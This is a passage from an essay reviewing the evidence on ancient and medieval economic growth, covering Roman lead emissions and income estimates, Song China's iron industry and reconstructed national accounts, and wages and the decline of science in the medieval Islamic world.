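Geography also exaggerates the rise. Under the first emperor, Augustus, Rome opened mines in northern Spain and Germany. According to the 2018 model, a tonne of lead released in the far north of Spain leaves two to three times as much in Greenland as a tonne from the older southern mines, and a tonne from the hills east of the Rhine leaves up to five times as much. Lead in the ice could therefore have increased even if total smelting had not. Andrew Wilson, who co-wrote the 2018 study, told the New York Times that lead doesn't closely reflect GDP but is probably the best overall indicator available (recounted in Smithsonian magazine's *Greenland’s Ice Provides a Year-By-Year Account of the Roman Empire’s Economy*).

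### Good years and bad years

Oddo and colleagues tested whether the lead record contains economic information. They compared lead emissions from 27 BCE to 180 CE with three things that probably affected the economy: summer temperatures estimated from tree rings, the number of silver coins minted, and whether Rome was at war. Their coin series comes from more than 3,000 buried hoards.

Together the three explain about a quarter of the variation in lead. Lead was higher by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much lead usually varied) when the summer was one degree warmer, as expected if warmth improved harvests and good harvests helped the rest of the economy. It was about half a standard deviation lower in war years. As a check, Oddo and colleagues ran the same analysis on ice from Mount Logan in Canada, which receives its pollution from north-east Asia, and found no relationship.

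Lead levels tended to be lower when Rome minted more silver coins. One possible reason is that refining silver produced only a small share of Roman lead. Oddo and colleagues calculate that even 50 tonnes of silver a year would have yielded only about 15,000 tonnes of lead, while the Empire may have produced more than 80,000 tonnes, much of it for pipes, roofs and building. They also suggest that emperors minted more coins when money was short, often by melting down old ones. The blogger jmuccigr (2018) had already questioned the link with coinage, because lead briefly rose to three or four times its usual level just after 800 BCE, when nobody was minting coins.

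These results are weaker than one might expect from 208 years of data. The lead series is smoothed over eleven years, so neighbouring values are not independent. The Canadian check has only 38 data points. The list of wars treats the conquest of Britain as a single war from 43 to 96 CE, which covers a quarter of the period. When Oddo and colleagues allow for a curved long-term trend, the effect of temperature falls by two-thirds and is no longer statistically significant, although the effects of coins and war remain.

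Oddo and colleagues also warn against using lead to measure output over many centuries, because this works only if lead kept the same importance in the economy and smelters released the same share of it. Without reliable population figures, the record also cannot show whether income per person rose.

*Lead pollution and the Roman economy* (Pavlyshyn, Johnstone and Saller, 2020) reached a more negative conclusion from the same lead series. According to Oddo and colleagues, the paper examined about five centuries, did not find the steady growth that most historians expect, and concluded that lead is not a reliable measure of growth. Oddo and colleagues object that Rome ruled only a small part of Europe in 200 BCE, so much of the early lead may not have been Roman. But the same objection applies to the fourfold increase, which comes from comparing the Empire with the late Republic. The lead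 in the ice is better evidence of good and bad decades within the Empire than of its long-run growth.

### What was a Roman income worth?

Estimates of Roman income differ widely. According to Mark Koyama's essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Peter Temin suggested that Roman Italy was about as rich per person as the Dutch Republic in 1600, and that the whole Empire may have matched Europe in 1700. The Maddison Project's estimates are much lower. Its 2023 figures, quoted in Asterisk's *GDP*, put annual income per person in 1 CE at $1,407 in Roman Italy and $1,275 in Greece, at 2011 prices. The Italian figure is less than $4 a day, about twice the World Bank's extreme poverty line at those prices.

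There are no Roman national accounts, so both estimates combine scattered ancient evidence with comparisons to better-documented societies. Hopkins called his method "wigwam" modelling because the guesses hold each other up. For example, total output must be enough to feed the population and pay the army, so a guess about any one of these limits the guesses about the others. The historian Walter Scheidel favours a Bayesian version, which starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and works out the range of incomes they imply. Scheidel (2022) argues that this improves on earlier estimates, but stresses that the ancient data are usually poor.

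Even estimates in Roman money vary. In the mid-1990s Hopkins estimated annual output per person at 250 sesterces, while Temin estimated 166 in 2006 and Peter Bang 230 in 2008. Temin's estimate is the lowest, yet he compares Rome very favourably with the Dutch, so his comparison depends heavily on how one converts sesterces into something measurable in 1600, such as wheat or wages.

If Temin's estimate is right, Rome was remarkably rich for an ancient society, but this does not mean it was close to industrialising, since the Dutch gains in productivity did not last either.

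### Did the Antonine plague end Roman growth?

The Antonine plague, probably smallpox, killed an estimated 5 to 10 million people, or roughly a tenth of the population. Its timing is the easiest part of the explanation to check, because the ice that shows the fall in lead is precisely dated. Jongman also finds that building activity in Germany and the length of thigh bones declined from the late second century.

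But the decline in lead may have started earlier. McConnell and colleagues find high emissions until the 160s, while Oddo and colleagues fit a curved trend that peaks in the first century, and describe lead as falling during the second century while coin output rose. The climate also became cooler and drier from about the late second century. One plague also cannot easily account for five centuries of low emissions. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* links the later part of the decline to another plague, a colder climate and the weakening of the western Roman state, and describes their relative importance as debated.

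A plague should have made the survivors richer, as the Black Death did in England. Jongman argues that Roman landowners prevented this by using the law against their tenants. Ordinary citizens lost legal protections, and tenants eventually lost the right to leave the land. In 180 CE, tenants on an estate in North Africa complained to the emperor about growing abuse. Comparing wages with prices would test this explanation directly, but the best evidence, from Egypt, shows only that both rose sharply. Historians do not know which rose more.

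The plague may explain why Roman growth ended, but it does not explain why the two centuries of peace before it brought no industrial revolution. A plague also does not rule out industrialising later, since England did so after the Black Death.

### Slaves and landowners

The evidence does not support the old explanation that slaves made labour so cheap that nobody had a reason to buy machines. Jongman reports that slave prices perhaps doubled in the late Republic even as the supply of slaves grew, so demand must have grown faster still, probably because hired workers were expensive. Wages are poorly documented but seem to have been well above subsistence in the early Empire. Romans were also beginning to use watermills in place of muscle power. Slavery may still have discouraged invention in other ways, for instance by denying enslaved workers any share of the gains.

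In *The Ancient Economy* (1973), the historian Moses Finley blamed the values of the rich, arguing that wealthy Romans had capital but spent it on land, public gifts and social standing instead of productive business. He also argued that markets were small and local, and that new techniques spread slowly if at all. Archaeological findings have undermined much of this. Devereaux notes that archaeologists have found evidence of long-distance trade in bulk staples, which Finley rejected, and that evidence of sophisticated Roman finance has also accumulated. The disdain for profit in Roman literature may have been a pose by landowners whose own incomes depended on markets.

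Some Romans openly celebrated commerce. In the second century the orator Aelius Aristides gave a speech praising the Empire's trade and manufacturing. Koyama, in an essay extracted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, grants that the speech was flattery but argues that nobody would have flattered a purely rural society in this way. Finley may still have been right that status influenced how the rich invested, but few historians now accept his broader account of the Roman economy.

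### Growth that came from trade

Most historians agree that at least some Roman growth was Smithian, meaning it came from trade and specialisation, as Adam Smith described. Roman rule suppressed piracy and joined the Mediterranean into one market. A farmer who trusts the market to supply grain can plant only olives, if olives grow best on that land. Total output then rises without new inventions. The larger market also helped spread existing technologies, such as watermills and better olive presses.

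This kind of growth slows once most regions have specialised and most farms have the best available tools. Devereaux describes it as a move from one stable level of output to a higher one. The higher level depended on political order, so output fell back when that order collapsed. Rome's growth therefore fits Goldstone's definition of an efflorescence and can be explained without a faster growth mode.

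African and Spanish oil jars found as far away as Britain are physical evidence of specialisation. In *The Economic Complexity of the Roman Empire*, Mazzamurro, Heřmánková and colleagues (2025) used the occupations named in inscriptions to estimate how varied each province's skills were. The most complex areas overlap significantly with the most complex economies today, though the researchers have no explanation for this. Inscriptions are an uneven sample, since many people never had their occupation recorded.

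It is harder to show that growth was levelling off before the plague. The early peak in lead is consistent with this, but lead is too poor a measure of output to prove it. The explanation is also incomplete, because trade gives merchants and craftsmen reasons to invent things too. Historians disagree about how fast Roman technology improved, but generally agree that the first two centuries of the Empire brought no fundamental change.

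### No use for a poor steam engine

Devereaux himself argues that the Romans had no profitable use for the first, very inefficient steam engines. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven spinning device in the first century CE, but it produced little power and used a lot of fuel. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 also wasted fuel, but it pumped water out of British coal mines, where fuel was almost free. Engineers could therefore improve it while it earned money.

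Romans burned some coal but relied mainly on wood and charcoal. The deep mines they drained were mostly for precious metals, and bringing fuel to a steam engine there would have cost more than using extra workers or animals. Romans would also have struggled to build the engine. Later Europeans had learned to make strong metal cylinders during three centuries of casting cannon, which the Romans didn't have. A better engine would have had few other uses, since Romans still spun thread by hand with drop spindles.

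Archaeologists can check much of Devereaux's account by looking for deep coal mines, spinning machinery and large metal cylinders, and their findings support it. This is good evidence that Rome could not have followed the British path in the first or second century, but much weaker evidence that it could not have industrialised in some other way.

*Romae Industriae*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Devereaux takes his list of requirements from a single case, Britain. *Why didn't the Roman Empire have an industrial revolution?* adds that he admits other paths may have existed but gives them no weight. Devereaux says he has not seen a plausible path that avoids both coal and textiles. Roman history cannot settle the dispute, because Rome lacked so many of the British conditions that nobody can tell which of them mattered. Song China is a more useful comparison, since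 it had a large iron industry and burned coal in its furnaces.

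## Why did Song China's growth not last?

The Northern Song dynasty ruled most of China from 960 to 1127, and it had several things that Rome lacked. Ironworkers smelted ore with coal, and printers used carved wooden blocks to make books. Merchants in Sichuan used paper notes in place of heavy iron coins, and the government took over issuing them in the 1020s. The capital, Kaifeng, may have had a million people. The historian Eric Jones considered Song China the first credible candidate for an industrial revolution anywhere, according to *Demystifying growth and development in North Song China, 960–1127* (Deng, 2013).

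### Coal and iron

Radiocarbon dating provides good evidence that the Song used coal to make iron. Wood contains radiocarbon, which decays over thousands of years, but coal is so old that it has none left. Researchers who dated three cast-iron objects from the Song and the later Yuan dynasty got ages of between 11,540 and 13,840 years, so the iron must have absorbed carbon from coal. Wagner (2001), in *Blast Furnaces in Song–Yuan China*, notes that founders probably melted the iron a second time to cast it, so the dates prove only that one of the two furnaces burned coal. He thinks the large blast furnaces very likely did, because they needed far more fuel and wood was scarce. In Britain, Abraham Darby first made a commercial success of smelting with coke, which is baked coal, in 1709.

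Song iron output is much less certain. In *A Revolution in the Chinese Iron and Coal Industries*, Hartwell (1962) estimated it at about 75,000 tons by multiplying the state's receipts in tax records of about 1078 by ten, assuming that the state took a tenth of output. He thought untaxed output might have been equally large. His later figure of 125,000 tons still appears in teaching materials such as Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China*.

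Hartwell cited Xuzhou as evidence for the multiplier. Officials there expected 2,340 tons of iron for making coins in 1084, while receipts in 1078 had been 206 tons, a little under a tenth of that. But miners found coal near Xuzhou around the start of 1079, so output may have risen between the two dates. Hartwell (1966), in *Markets, Technology, and the Structure of Enterprise*, considered this and thought such a fast increase unlikely. The tax rate is also in doubt. Deng describes a rule that gave the state a fifth of output, which would cut Hartwell's estimate of 75,000 tons roughly in half.

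Other historians have estimated output from how much iron people used. Deng lists estimates of about 70,000 tonnes by Qi Xia and Wang Lingling and only 10,000 by Liu Sen. Wagner calls Hartwell's method seriously flawed but his total quite credible. Even Hartwell's total comes to only 1.2 kilograms of iron per person per year, so a boom in iron could have had little direct effect on average income.

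### Rebuilding the national accounts

Hartwell also noted that the government minted 277,000 strings of a thousand coins in 738 and more than six million a year in the 1080s, an increase far larger than the rise in prices and population. He took this as a sign that income per person might have grown, but warned that people used much of the new money for trade they had previously done without coins.

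Broadberry, Guan and Li (2017, published in a journal in 2018), in *China, Europe and the Great Divergence*, tried to estimate income directly for the years from 980 to 1840. For farming, which made up about two-thirds of the economy, they multiplied the area of cultivated land by the average grain yield. For industry, they used records of salt, iron and copper production, and assumed that cloth output grew in line with population. They estimated trade from the quantity of goods to be sold, and government services from the pay of soldiers and officials. They weighted each part by its share of the economy in 1840 and divided the total by population.

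The table gives their revised figures, with 1840 set at 100. There are no estimates for the years between 1120 and 1400.

| Year | Population | Total output | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 9 | 12.5 | 138 |
| 1020 | 12 | 20 | 170 |
| 1120 | 30 | 37 | 122 |
| 1400 | 17 | 22 | 128 |
| 1620 | 35 | 48 | 136 |
| 1700 | 34 | 58 | 172 |
| 1840 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Total output nearly tripled under the Northern Song, doubling about every 90 years. That is ten times as fast as in Hanson's farming mode, though some of the growth was probably recovery from the wars before 960. Income per person rose for only about forty years, then fell by 28% in the century to 1120 because the population grew faster than output. On these figures, the Song barely qualifies as an efflorescence.

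### An error and a deeper weakness

The first version of the accounts seriously overstated how much the government produced early in the Ming dynasty (1368–1644). Solar (2021) noticed in *China's GDP* that it put the government's output at over 35% of GDP. The army had at most 1.8 million of about 14 million male workers, and soldiers earned about as much as day labourers, so the true share could hardly have been above 15%.

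In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, a reply to Solar, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) accepted that their Ming records had included other state spending, such as the cost of the royal family. The correction lowered estimated Ming income by an average of 13.8% but Song income by only 2.6%. The early Ming, which had appeared about as rich as the Song at its peak, now appeared clearly poorer.

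Solar's other criticism is harder to answer. He calculates that more than 92% of the estimate depends on grain output and population. When he applied the same shortcut to England, estimated income per person stayed roughly constant for six centuries, although more detailed records show that it tripled. The method missed England's shift into industry, trade and more valuable farm products.

Broadberry and colleagues reply that China went through no such shift, since it was still a poor farming country in the nineteenth century. But that does not rule out a temporary shift under the Song. They assume that cloth output followed population, so their accounts could not show any textile boom, or any gains from regional specialisation, which some economists consider the main source of Song growth. They may therefore overstate the fall in income after 1020.

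The population figures are also uncertain. Song officials counted households and adult men but left out women, and historians' estimates of the average household range from 5 to 7.5 people. This uncertainty affects the estimated level of income more than its trend. Deng finds that sales of salt, which people need in fairly fixed amounts, grew by about 1% a year between 995 and 1078. That is close to the growth in the number of households, so the population boom was probably real.

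### Was Song China richer than Europe?

Broadberry and Zhai compare the richest regions of China and Europe and estimate that income per person around Kaifeng in the eleventh century was more than twice Britain's. No direct measure of income in Kaifeng exists. According to VoxEU, they based the estimate on farm output per person, which was about 65% above the Chinese average, and on the share of people living in cities, which was more than three times the average.

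This comparison is between a capital with its surroundings and a whole country, so it does not show that ordinary Chinese people were twice as rich as ordinary Britons. In Solar's figures for 1090, income per person was $733 in China as a whole and $723 in Britain, in 1990 prices. Some of the capital's wealth also came from taxes collected elsewhere, as in Rome. Kaifeng was still well ahead of Italy, then the richest part of Europe, so it may have been the richest region in the world.

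Broadberry and Zhai also estimate TFP, and find it grew under the Northern Song and mostly fell under the Ming and the Qing (1644–1912). Education makes up one-fifth of the inputs in their calculation, and they measure it by the number of book titles. Their book data start only in 1131, and they set education growth to zero for the Northern Song. This implies education per person fell by 0.87% a year during the first great age of printing, which is hard to believe.

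The last column of the table repeats their calculation, assuming that education kept pace with population. All figures are percentages per year.

| Period | Income per person | TFP, as published | TFP if education followed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980s–1120s (Northern Song) | −0.09 | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| 1120s–1400s | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| 1400s–1620s (Ming) | +0.03 | −0.18 | +0.03 |
| 1620s–1690s (Ming to Qing) | +0.20 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
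| 1690s–1840s (Qing) | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

The contrast between a productive Song and a declining Ming depends entirely on the book counts, although the decline under the Qing does not. Chinese inventions are better evidence of Song progress than the productivity estimates. They included seed drills, improved harrows and large ocean-going ships, and farmers adopted a quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam.

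### When did Europe pull ahead?

Historians call the gap that opened between Europe and Asia the Great Divergence, a term Kenneth Pomeranz coined in 2000. In the older view, associated with Max Weber and David Landes, Europe had been rising since the Middle Ages while Asia stagnated. Goldstone (2015), in *Great Divergence and Great Convergence in a Global Perspective*, contrasts this view with that of the California School, a group that includes Pomeranz and himself. Its members argued that the most advanced parts of China were about as rich as those of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Europe then quickly pulled ahead.

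Broadberry and Zhai date the split to about 1700. Their Chinese evidence after 1400 comes from the Yangzi Delta, the area around modern Shanghai. The delta was about as rich as Italy at the start of the Ming dynasty and stayed ahead of Britain until the end of the seventeenth century. Its income then declined for more than a century while Britain's rose.

Both sides have moved towards this date. According to Broadberry and colleagues, Pomeranz accepted in 2011 that he had exaggerated when he claimed China was level with Europe as late as 1800, and he now prefers a date between 1700 and 1750 for when China fell behind. Goldstone also accepts that equality in 1800 is in doubt.

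Solar thinks the split may be older. In his figures the delta was 20–40% poorer than the richest European country throughout the Ming, and almost caught up around 1700. He suspects that this late recovery appears because China's population in 1700 has been underestimated. A higher estimate by the historian Cao Shuji would remove the recovery, and the gap would then date back to the fifteenth or sixteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues reply that another recent set of population figures matches theirs. War and famine had also killed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the population, which left more land for each survivor, so some rise in income is plausible.

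The evidence is fairly strong that China had fallen behind by 1750, before British factories could have made much difference. It is weaker on whether China began to fall behind in 1500 or in 1700. An early start would suggest lasting differences between the two societies, while a late one would make chance a more plausible explanation.

### Did conquest end Song growth?

In 1127 the Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, captured Kaifeng and northern China. The Song court kept the south until the Mongols completed their conquest in 1279. The Jurchen invasion badly damaged the iron industry, because two northern prefectures had supplied over 75% of the iron owed to the state. Hartwell describes 36 smelters at Liguo that had each employed more than a hundred workers, but he found no mention of the site's mines in Chinese sources between 1126 and 1883.

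But growth had nearly stopped before the Jurchen invasion. In the revised accounts, total output rose by less than 2% between 1100 and 1120, while the population rose by 8%. The Jurchen also made iron on a large scale. Archaeologists have found more than fifty smelting sites around one twelfth-century mine in their homeland.

The conquest was also partly a result of Song policy. Deng explains that the first Song emperor, who had seized power in a coup, separated generals from their troops so that nobody could do the same. By one count, the resulting army won only one of 81 clashes with the Khitans, its earlier northern rivals. Conquest probably explains the collapse of northern ironmaking, but China later had long periods of peace under the Ming and Qing without an industrial revolution.

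### Elvin's trap

In 1973 the historian Mark Elvin proposed that China had fallen into a "high-level equilibrium trap". Its farmers were already so skilled that they could raise yields only slightly without modern inputs such as chemical fertiliser. The population grew until it used up almost all the surplus. This left labour cheap and land, materials and capital expensive, so people had little reason to invent labour-saving machines.

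Suppose a spinning machine costs 100 silver coins a year and replaces ten workers. It is worth buying if each worker earns 15 coins a year, because it saves 150 in wages, but it loses money if each earns 8, because it saves only 80. An inventive and commercially advanced society can therefore have good reason not to mechanise if its wages are low.

The Qing record fits this account quite well. Cultivated land per person fell from a peak of about 0.6 hectares under the Song to 0.2 by the late Qing, while grain yields rose by only about half. The share of men working in farming hardly changed between 1734 and 1898. Productivity grew in the seventeenth century, when labour was scarce after the wars, and fell once the population recovered. But the trap does not explain why Song growth ended, because land per person was then at its highest. Deng argues that farmers could still find new land until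 about 1750. And although cheap labour makes machines less profitable, a good enough machine would pay even at low wages.

### Science, examinations and the single state

Joseph Needham, a British historian of Chinese science, asked why modern science developed in Europe when China had been ahead in many techniques. Broadberry and Zhai cite an answer by the economist Justin Yifu Lin. Before modern science, most inventions came from farmers and craftsmen who noticed something useful at work. China led because it had more people and therefore more such discoveries, as in Kremer's model. Population size mattered less once invention came to depend on planned experiments and mathematics. Lin argues that China failed to make this change because its civil service examinations drew talented people into studying the Confucian classics.

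The timing is a problem for this explanation too, since the Song greatly expanded the examinations during China's most inventive period. Officials later narrowed the set of approved commentaries, which may have done more harm than the examinations themselves. Broadberry and Zhai show that the number of famous scientists grew faster in Britain than in China from the seventeenth century, but this was long after the Song, and different historians compiled the lists of scientists for the two countries. A lack of modern science also cannot explain why growth stopped in the twelfth century, because no country had modern science then.

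Other historians blame China's political unity. In Europe, an inventor or explorer whom one ruler turned away could try another, as Columbus did. In a unified empire, one decision could close off an activity everywhere. The Qing government, for example, banned maritime trade from 1661 to 1683. The Song partly supports this argument, because it was one of several rival states and its army was a major customer for iron. But unity also has advantages, such as the large internal market that helped Rome grow. Competition between states was also not enough by itself to sustain growth, since most of Europe had no lasting growth in income per person between 1300 and 1800. The medieval Islamic world offers another test, because it was divided among competing rulers for much of its history and had a strong scientific tradition.

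## What happened to growth and science in the medieval Islamic world?

The Abbasid caliphs took power in 750 and ruled lands stretching from North Africa to Central Asia, with Iraq at the centre. Historians often describe the next three centuries as a Golden Age of prosperity and science, followed by a long decline. The claims about prosperity and science need separate evidence, because scientists can flourish at a ruler's court while most people stay poor, and an economy can grow without much science.

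### Wages after a plague

In *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014) estimated how much unskilled workers in Cairo and Baghdad could buy. They collected wages and prices from papyri, chronicles and the Geniza documents, a huge store of papers from a Cairo synagogue. They divided the wage by the cost of supporting a family of four, including a basic diet of wheat, beans, olive oil and a little meat, as well as clothing, fuel and rent.

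Skilled workers and landowners earned more than labourers, so Pamuk and Shatzmiller multiplied the result by an assumed ratio of average income to the unskilled wage. They then multiplied this by $275, a subsistence income in 1990 prices.

| Place and date | Wage (1 = family subsistence) | Assumed ratio | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 760 | 2.07 | 1.4–1.6 | $800–910 |
| Iraq, 760 | 1.90 | 1.7–1.9 | $890–990 |
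| Egypt, 1060 | 1.77 | 1.5–1.7 | $730–830 |
| Iraq, 1060 | 1.65 | 1.7–1.9 | $770–860 |
| Egypt, 1220 | 1.41 | 1.5–1.7 | $580–660 |
| Iraq, 1220 | 1.55 | 1.5–1.7 | $640–720 |
| Egypt, 1430 | 1.54 | 1.4–1.6 | $590–680 |

The incomes are much less certain than the wages. In 760 and 1060 labourers earned more in Egypt than in Iraq, and Iraq's estimated income is higher only because its ratio is higher, to allow for its larger number of skilled workers. The Baghdad wages are also weak evidence, with fewer than a dozen observations on each side of the year 1000. Still, Iraq in 1060 was probably at least as rich as Song China, for which Solar's estimate is $733 in the same prices.

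These incomes were highest at the start of the Golden Age and fell during it. Pamuk and Shatzmiller attribute the high starting point to the Justinian plague, which broke out in 541 and recurred until the mid-eighth century. It may have killed 30% of the people in the Byzantine Empire, which then included Egypt and Syria. Wages then rose, as they did in England after the Black Death. Assuming 25 working days a month, a Cairo labourer's daily wage bought about 12 kilograms of wheat in 760 but only 6 in 1060. A family of four needed about 3.5.

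### New techniques or fewer people?

Pamuk and Shatzmiller argue that high wages also helped start real growth. Well-paid workers could afford meat, fruit, better cloth and even books, which gave farmers and craftsmen a reason to produce them. Rulers extended irrigation, and Iraqi farmers took up rice, sugar cane, cotton and many other new crops. Paper spread in the eighth and ninth centuries. Baghdad grew to perhaps 300,000–400,000 people, and more than a fifth of Iraq's population lived in cities, so farmers had to produce a large surplus to feed them. Merchants brought spices from India and China. Pamuk and Shatzmiller admit that the link from the plague to these changes is partly speculative.

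The use of money in trade grew. Shatzmiller (2011), in *Economic Performance and Economic Growth in the Early Islamic World*, reports counts of Islamic silver coins from buried hoards, many of them along the trade routes to northern Europe. About 17,000 of the coins date from the eighth century, 67,000 from the ninth and 183,000 from the tenth. But higher prices absorbed much of the new money. Between 760 and 950 the price of wheat in Baghdad rose elevenfold in gold, while wages rose only sevenfold.

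In the formula that Bouscasse and colleagues used for England, 1% more people lower wages by about 0.7%. Applying it to the Middle East gives a rough idea of how much productivity improved. One estimate has the population of most of the region growing by about 25% between 750 and 1000, which by this formula would have lowered wages by 14%. Iraqi wages fell by 13% between 760 and 1060, so if Iraq's population also grew by 25%, productivity hardly improved. If the population doubled instead, productivity must have risen by about 40%, or 0.1% a year.

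Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Pamuk and Shatzmiller think migration from Arabia helped Iraq recover early. Three years earlier, Shatzmiller had emphasised that plague kept labour scarce for three centuries and that the cultivated area around Baghdad had shrunk. Irrigated farming may also have responded to population differently from English farming, because maintaining canals takes many workers.

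Pamuk and Shatzmiller's evidence for better productivity is that wages fell less in Iraq than in Egypt, although Iraq's population recovered faster. But by 1060 wages had fallen by about the same proportion in both. The gap opened later, and by 1220 wages were down 18% in Iraq and 32% in Egypt. An equal fall despite faster population growth would still suggest a small advantage for Iraq.

The Golden Age has been called an efflorescence. Its new crops and large cities fit that description, but income per person does not, because it fell as the population recovered. The same happened in Song China after 1020.

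High wages after a plague were also not enough to start a golden age. The Black Death killed a quarter to a third of Egypt's people, and later outbreaks may have raised the total loss above 40%. Wages rose at first, but by 1430 income was hardly higher than in 1220. The historian Stuart Borsch suggests that too few workers were left to maintain the irrigation system, so farms became less productive.

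### Counting books and scientists

The evidence on science comes mainly from counting books and their authors. In *Religion and the Rise and Fall of Islamic Science*, Chaney (2016) searched Harvard's library for works by authors with Islamic-sounding names. About 10% of the books by authors who died between 800 and 1100 were on scientific subjects. The share fell to 5% for the twelfth century and 2% for the eighteenth. Over the same period, the share on Islamic law and mysticism rose from 13% to more than 20%.

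Harvard's librarians may have bought fewer late scientific works because Western scholars assumed there were none worth having. Chaney calculates that Harvard's collection would have to over-represent early science by a factor of 2.5 to explain the whole decline. He also used a catalogue of about 15,000 books that the Ottoman scholar Kâtip Çelebi compiled in seventeenth-century Istanbul. Commentaries and other derivative works rise from 13% of its books before 1100 to 42% in the fifteenth century. The catalogue does not generally record subjects, so this rise is not evidence that scholars wrote less science.

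In a later paper with the same title, Chaney (2023) counted authors instead, using library records and medieval biographical dictionaries. The table gives his shares and the number of scientists calculated from them.

| Century of death | Authors | Scientists | Share who were scientists | Share linked to a madrasa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 2,861 | 100 | 3.5% | 0% |
| Tenth | 5,282 | 211 | 4.0% | 0.2% |
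| Eleventh | 6,540 | 194 | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Twelfth | 5,242 | 142 | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Thirteenth | 5,437 | 161 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Fourteenth | 3,727 | 75 | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| Fifteenth | 2,799 | 40 | 1.4% | 7.2% |

The biographical dictionaries show a decline even without the library records, so modern collectors cannot have caused all of it.

*Arabic Science in Decline?* (Solomon 2022), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, uses records of about 17,000 manuscript titles from more than 2,500 libraries. Science made up 13% of titles before 1000, 18% in the eleventh century and about 7% in the twelfth, and never regained its earlier share. By Solomon's estimates, the number of scientific titles fell from about 2.3 a year in the eleventh century to 0.5 in the twelfth, but recovered to 2.3 by the sixteenth. Religious writing grew much faster, which kept the share of science low.

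Both researchers date the turning point to the mid-eleventh century, Chaney to 1048 and Solomon to 1039, with a second break in 1184. These dates are less precise than they look, because both counts date a book by its author's death. Avicenna and Ibn al-Haytham, two of the greatest and most prolific scientists, died in 1037 and about 1040, and a few such deaths can make a gradual change look sudden.

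### Did religious leaders cause the change?

Chaney attributes the decline to a change in who paid scholars. Early Abbasid officials supported science partly because algebra and trigonometry helped them at work. From the eleventh century, rulers and rich donors founded madrasas, colleges that mainly taught Islamic law, and religious scholars gained salaries and influence. Ambitious students then had more reason to study law than astronomy. Some religious leaders also distrusted science. The theologian al-Ghazali warned that students who admired the precision of mathematics might come to trust philosophers about religion too.

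Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. In 80 cities, the share of scientists fell only after the first madrasa opened. Madrasas reached the western Islamic world late, and Chaney finds that science there did not decline until the fifteenth century.

The decline in the east is harder to attribute to madrasas. The share of eastern authors who were scientists fell from 5% before 1000 to 3.5% in the eleventh century, stayed near that level for two more centuries, and fell to 2.5% in the fourteenth. Fewer than 1% of eastern authors who died in the eleventh century had a known madrasa post, so the first fall came before most of the madrasas. Chaney answers that religious leaders probably gained power before they could build and staff them. Comparing madrasa authors directly with other authors also gives only weak evidence. In the Harvard data, the share of madrasa authors' output devoted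 to science was 5 percentage points lower than that of other authors, but only 3 points lower, with a standard error of 2, when compared with authors of the same century.

Solomon finds in the manuscript records that science in the western Islamic world declined in the twelfth century, at the same time as in the east, although Tunis had no madrasa until 1249. He concludes that religious scholars absorbed science instead of suppressing it. Mosques employed astronomers to set prayer times, and jurists used arithmetic to divide inheritances. These practical uses sustained science but gave scholars less reason to explore beyond them.

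### What the counts miss

The historians George Saliba, Dimitri Gutas and Sonja Brentjes reject the claim that science in the Islamic world declined in the medieval period, and several achievements support their view. In the thirteenth century Ibn al-Nafis discovered that blood passes from the heart through the lungs. Nasir al-Din al-Tusi showed how two circular motions can combine to produce motion in a straight line, a device that Copernicus later used. Al-Farisi studied the colours of the rainbow by experiment, and the ruler Ulugh Beg built a great observatory in Samarkand in the fifteenth century. Saliba dates the decline to the sixteenth century at the earliest and tentatively links it to Europe's discovery of the Americas.

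They also dispute the idea that religion and science were in conflict. Ibn al-Nafis was a jurist who lectured at a madrasa, and the astronomer Ibn al-Shatir worked as a mosque timekeeper. Gutas points out that critics of Greek learning often attacked magic, astrology or Aristotle's dogmas. Saliba argues that religious hostility to astrology improved astronomy by pushing astronomers to describe how the heavens move instead of how they influence people.

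A book count cannot measure the quality of this work, because it gives a routine textbook the same weight as a major discovery. Counting commentaries as derivative is especially misleading, since Ibn al-Nafis described the movement of blood through the lungs in a commentary on Avicenna. But a few brilliant astronomers do not show that science attracted as many scholars as before. The counts are good evidence that a smaller share of learned people worked on science after the eleventh century, while the discoveries show that the best scientists were still making advances. The total number of scientists remains unclear, because Chaney's numbers fall while Solomon's recover.

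### Why did growth not continue?

In a Malthusian economy, incomes are expected to fall as the population recovers. It is harder to explain why techniques did not improve fast enough to prevent the fall. The decline of science does not obviously explain this, since incomes were falling before it began. Chaney also uses the number of authors who died each year as a rough measure of city growth, and that number shows no lasting fall after 1100 outside the west.

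The break-up of the Abbasid state does not fit the dates of the decline well either. The caliphs controlled no territory after 945, yet the hoards contain more coins from the tenth century than from any other, and Central Asian mines kept supplying silver. A day's wage in Baghdad bought more wheat in 1060 than in 950. Scientists were also most numerous in the tenth and eleventh centuries, when rival courts could compete for them. This supports the argument that political division helps inventive people find patrons, but in this case division did not lead to sustained growth.

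The Mongols sacked Baghdad in 1258, killed the last caliph there and damaged irrigation systems across the region. Iraqi income had already fallen by more than a quarter since 760. Nobody has found records of Iraqi wages from the century after the conquest, so its effect on living standards is unknown. Pamuk and Shatzmiller suspect that historians have exaggerated the long-term damage, but Chaney cites evidence that the damage lasted. Egypt, which the Mongols did not conquer, also had no sustained growth.

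The political scientist Ahmet Kuru blames an alliance between religious scholars and the state, which he says weakened merchants and independent thinkers. Solomon adds that military dynasties from outside the old heartlands needed religious scholars to make their rule legitimate. These dynasties also paid soldiers with the right to collect land revenue, which discouraged investment in farming. This might explain why later centuries brought no second golden age, but the evidence is mostly about scholars' careers, not farms or workshops.

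The economist Timur Kuran points to commercial law. As Shatzmiller summarises his argument, Islamic law divided a dead person's property among many heirs, which broke up business partnerships, and it had no equivalent of the European corporation, which outlives its owners. She replies that heirs in fifteenth-century Granada kept shared property whole by paying each other for their shares, and that jurists regularly adapted the law to new conditions. Her examples show that families could work around the inheritance rules, but not that merchants could build large, permanent companies, and the lack of such companies is the more important part of Kuran's argument.

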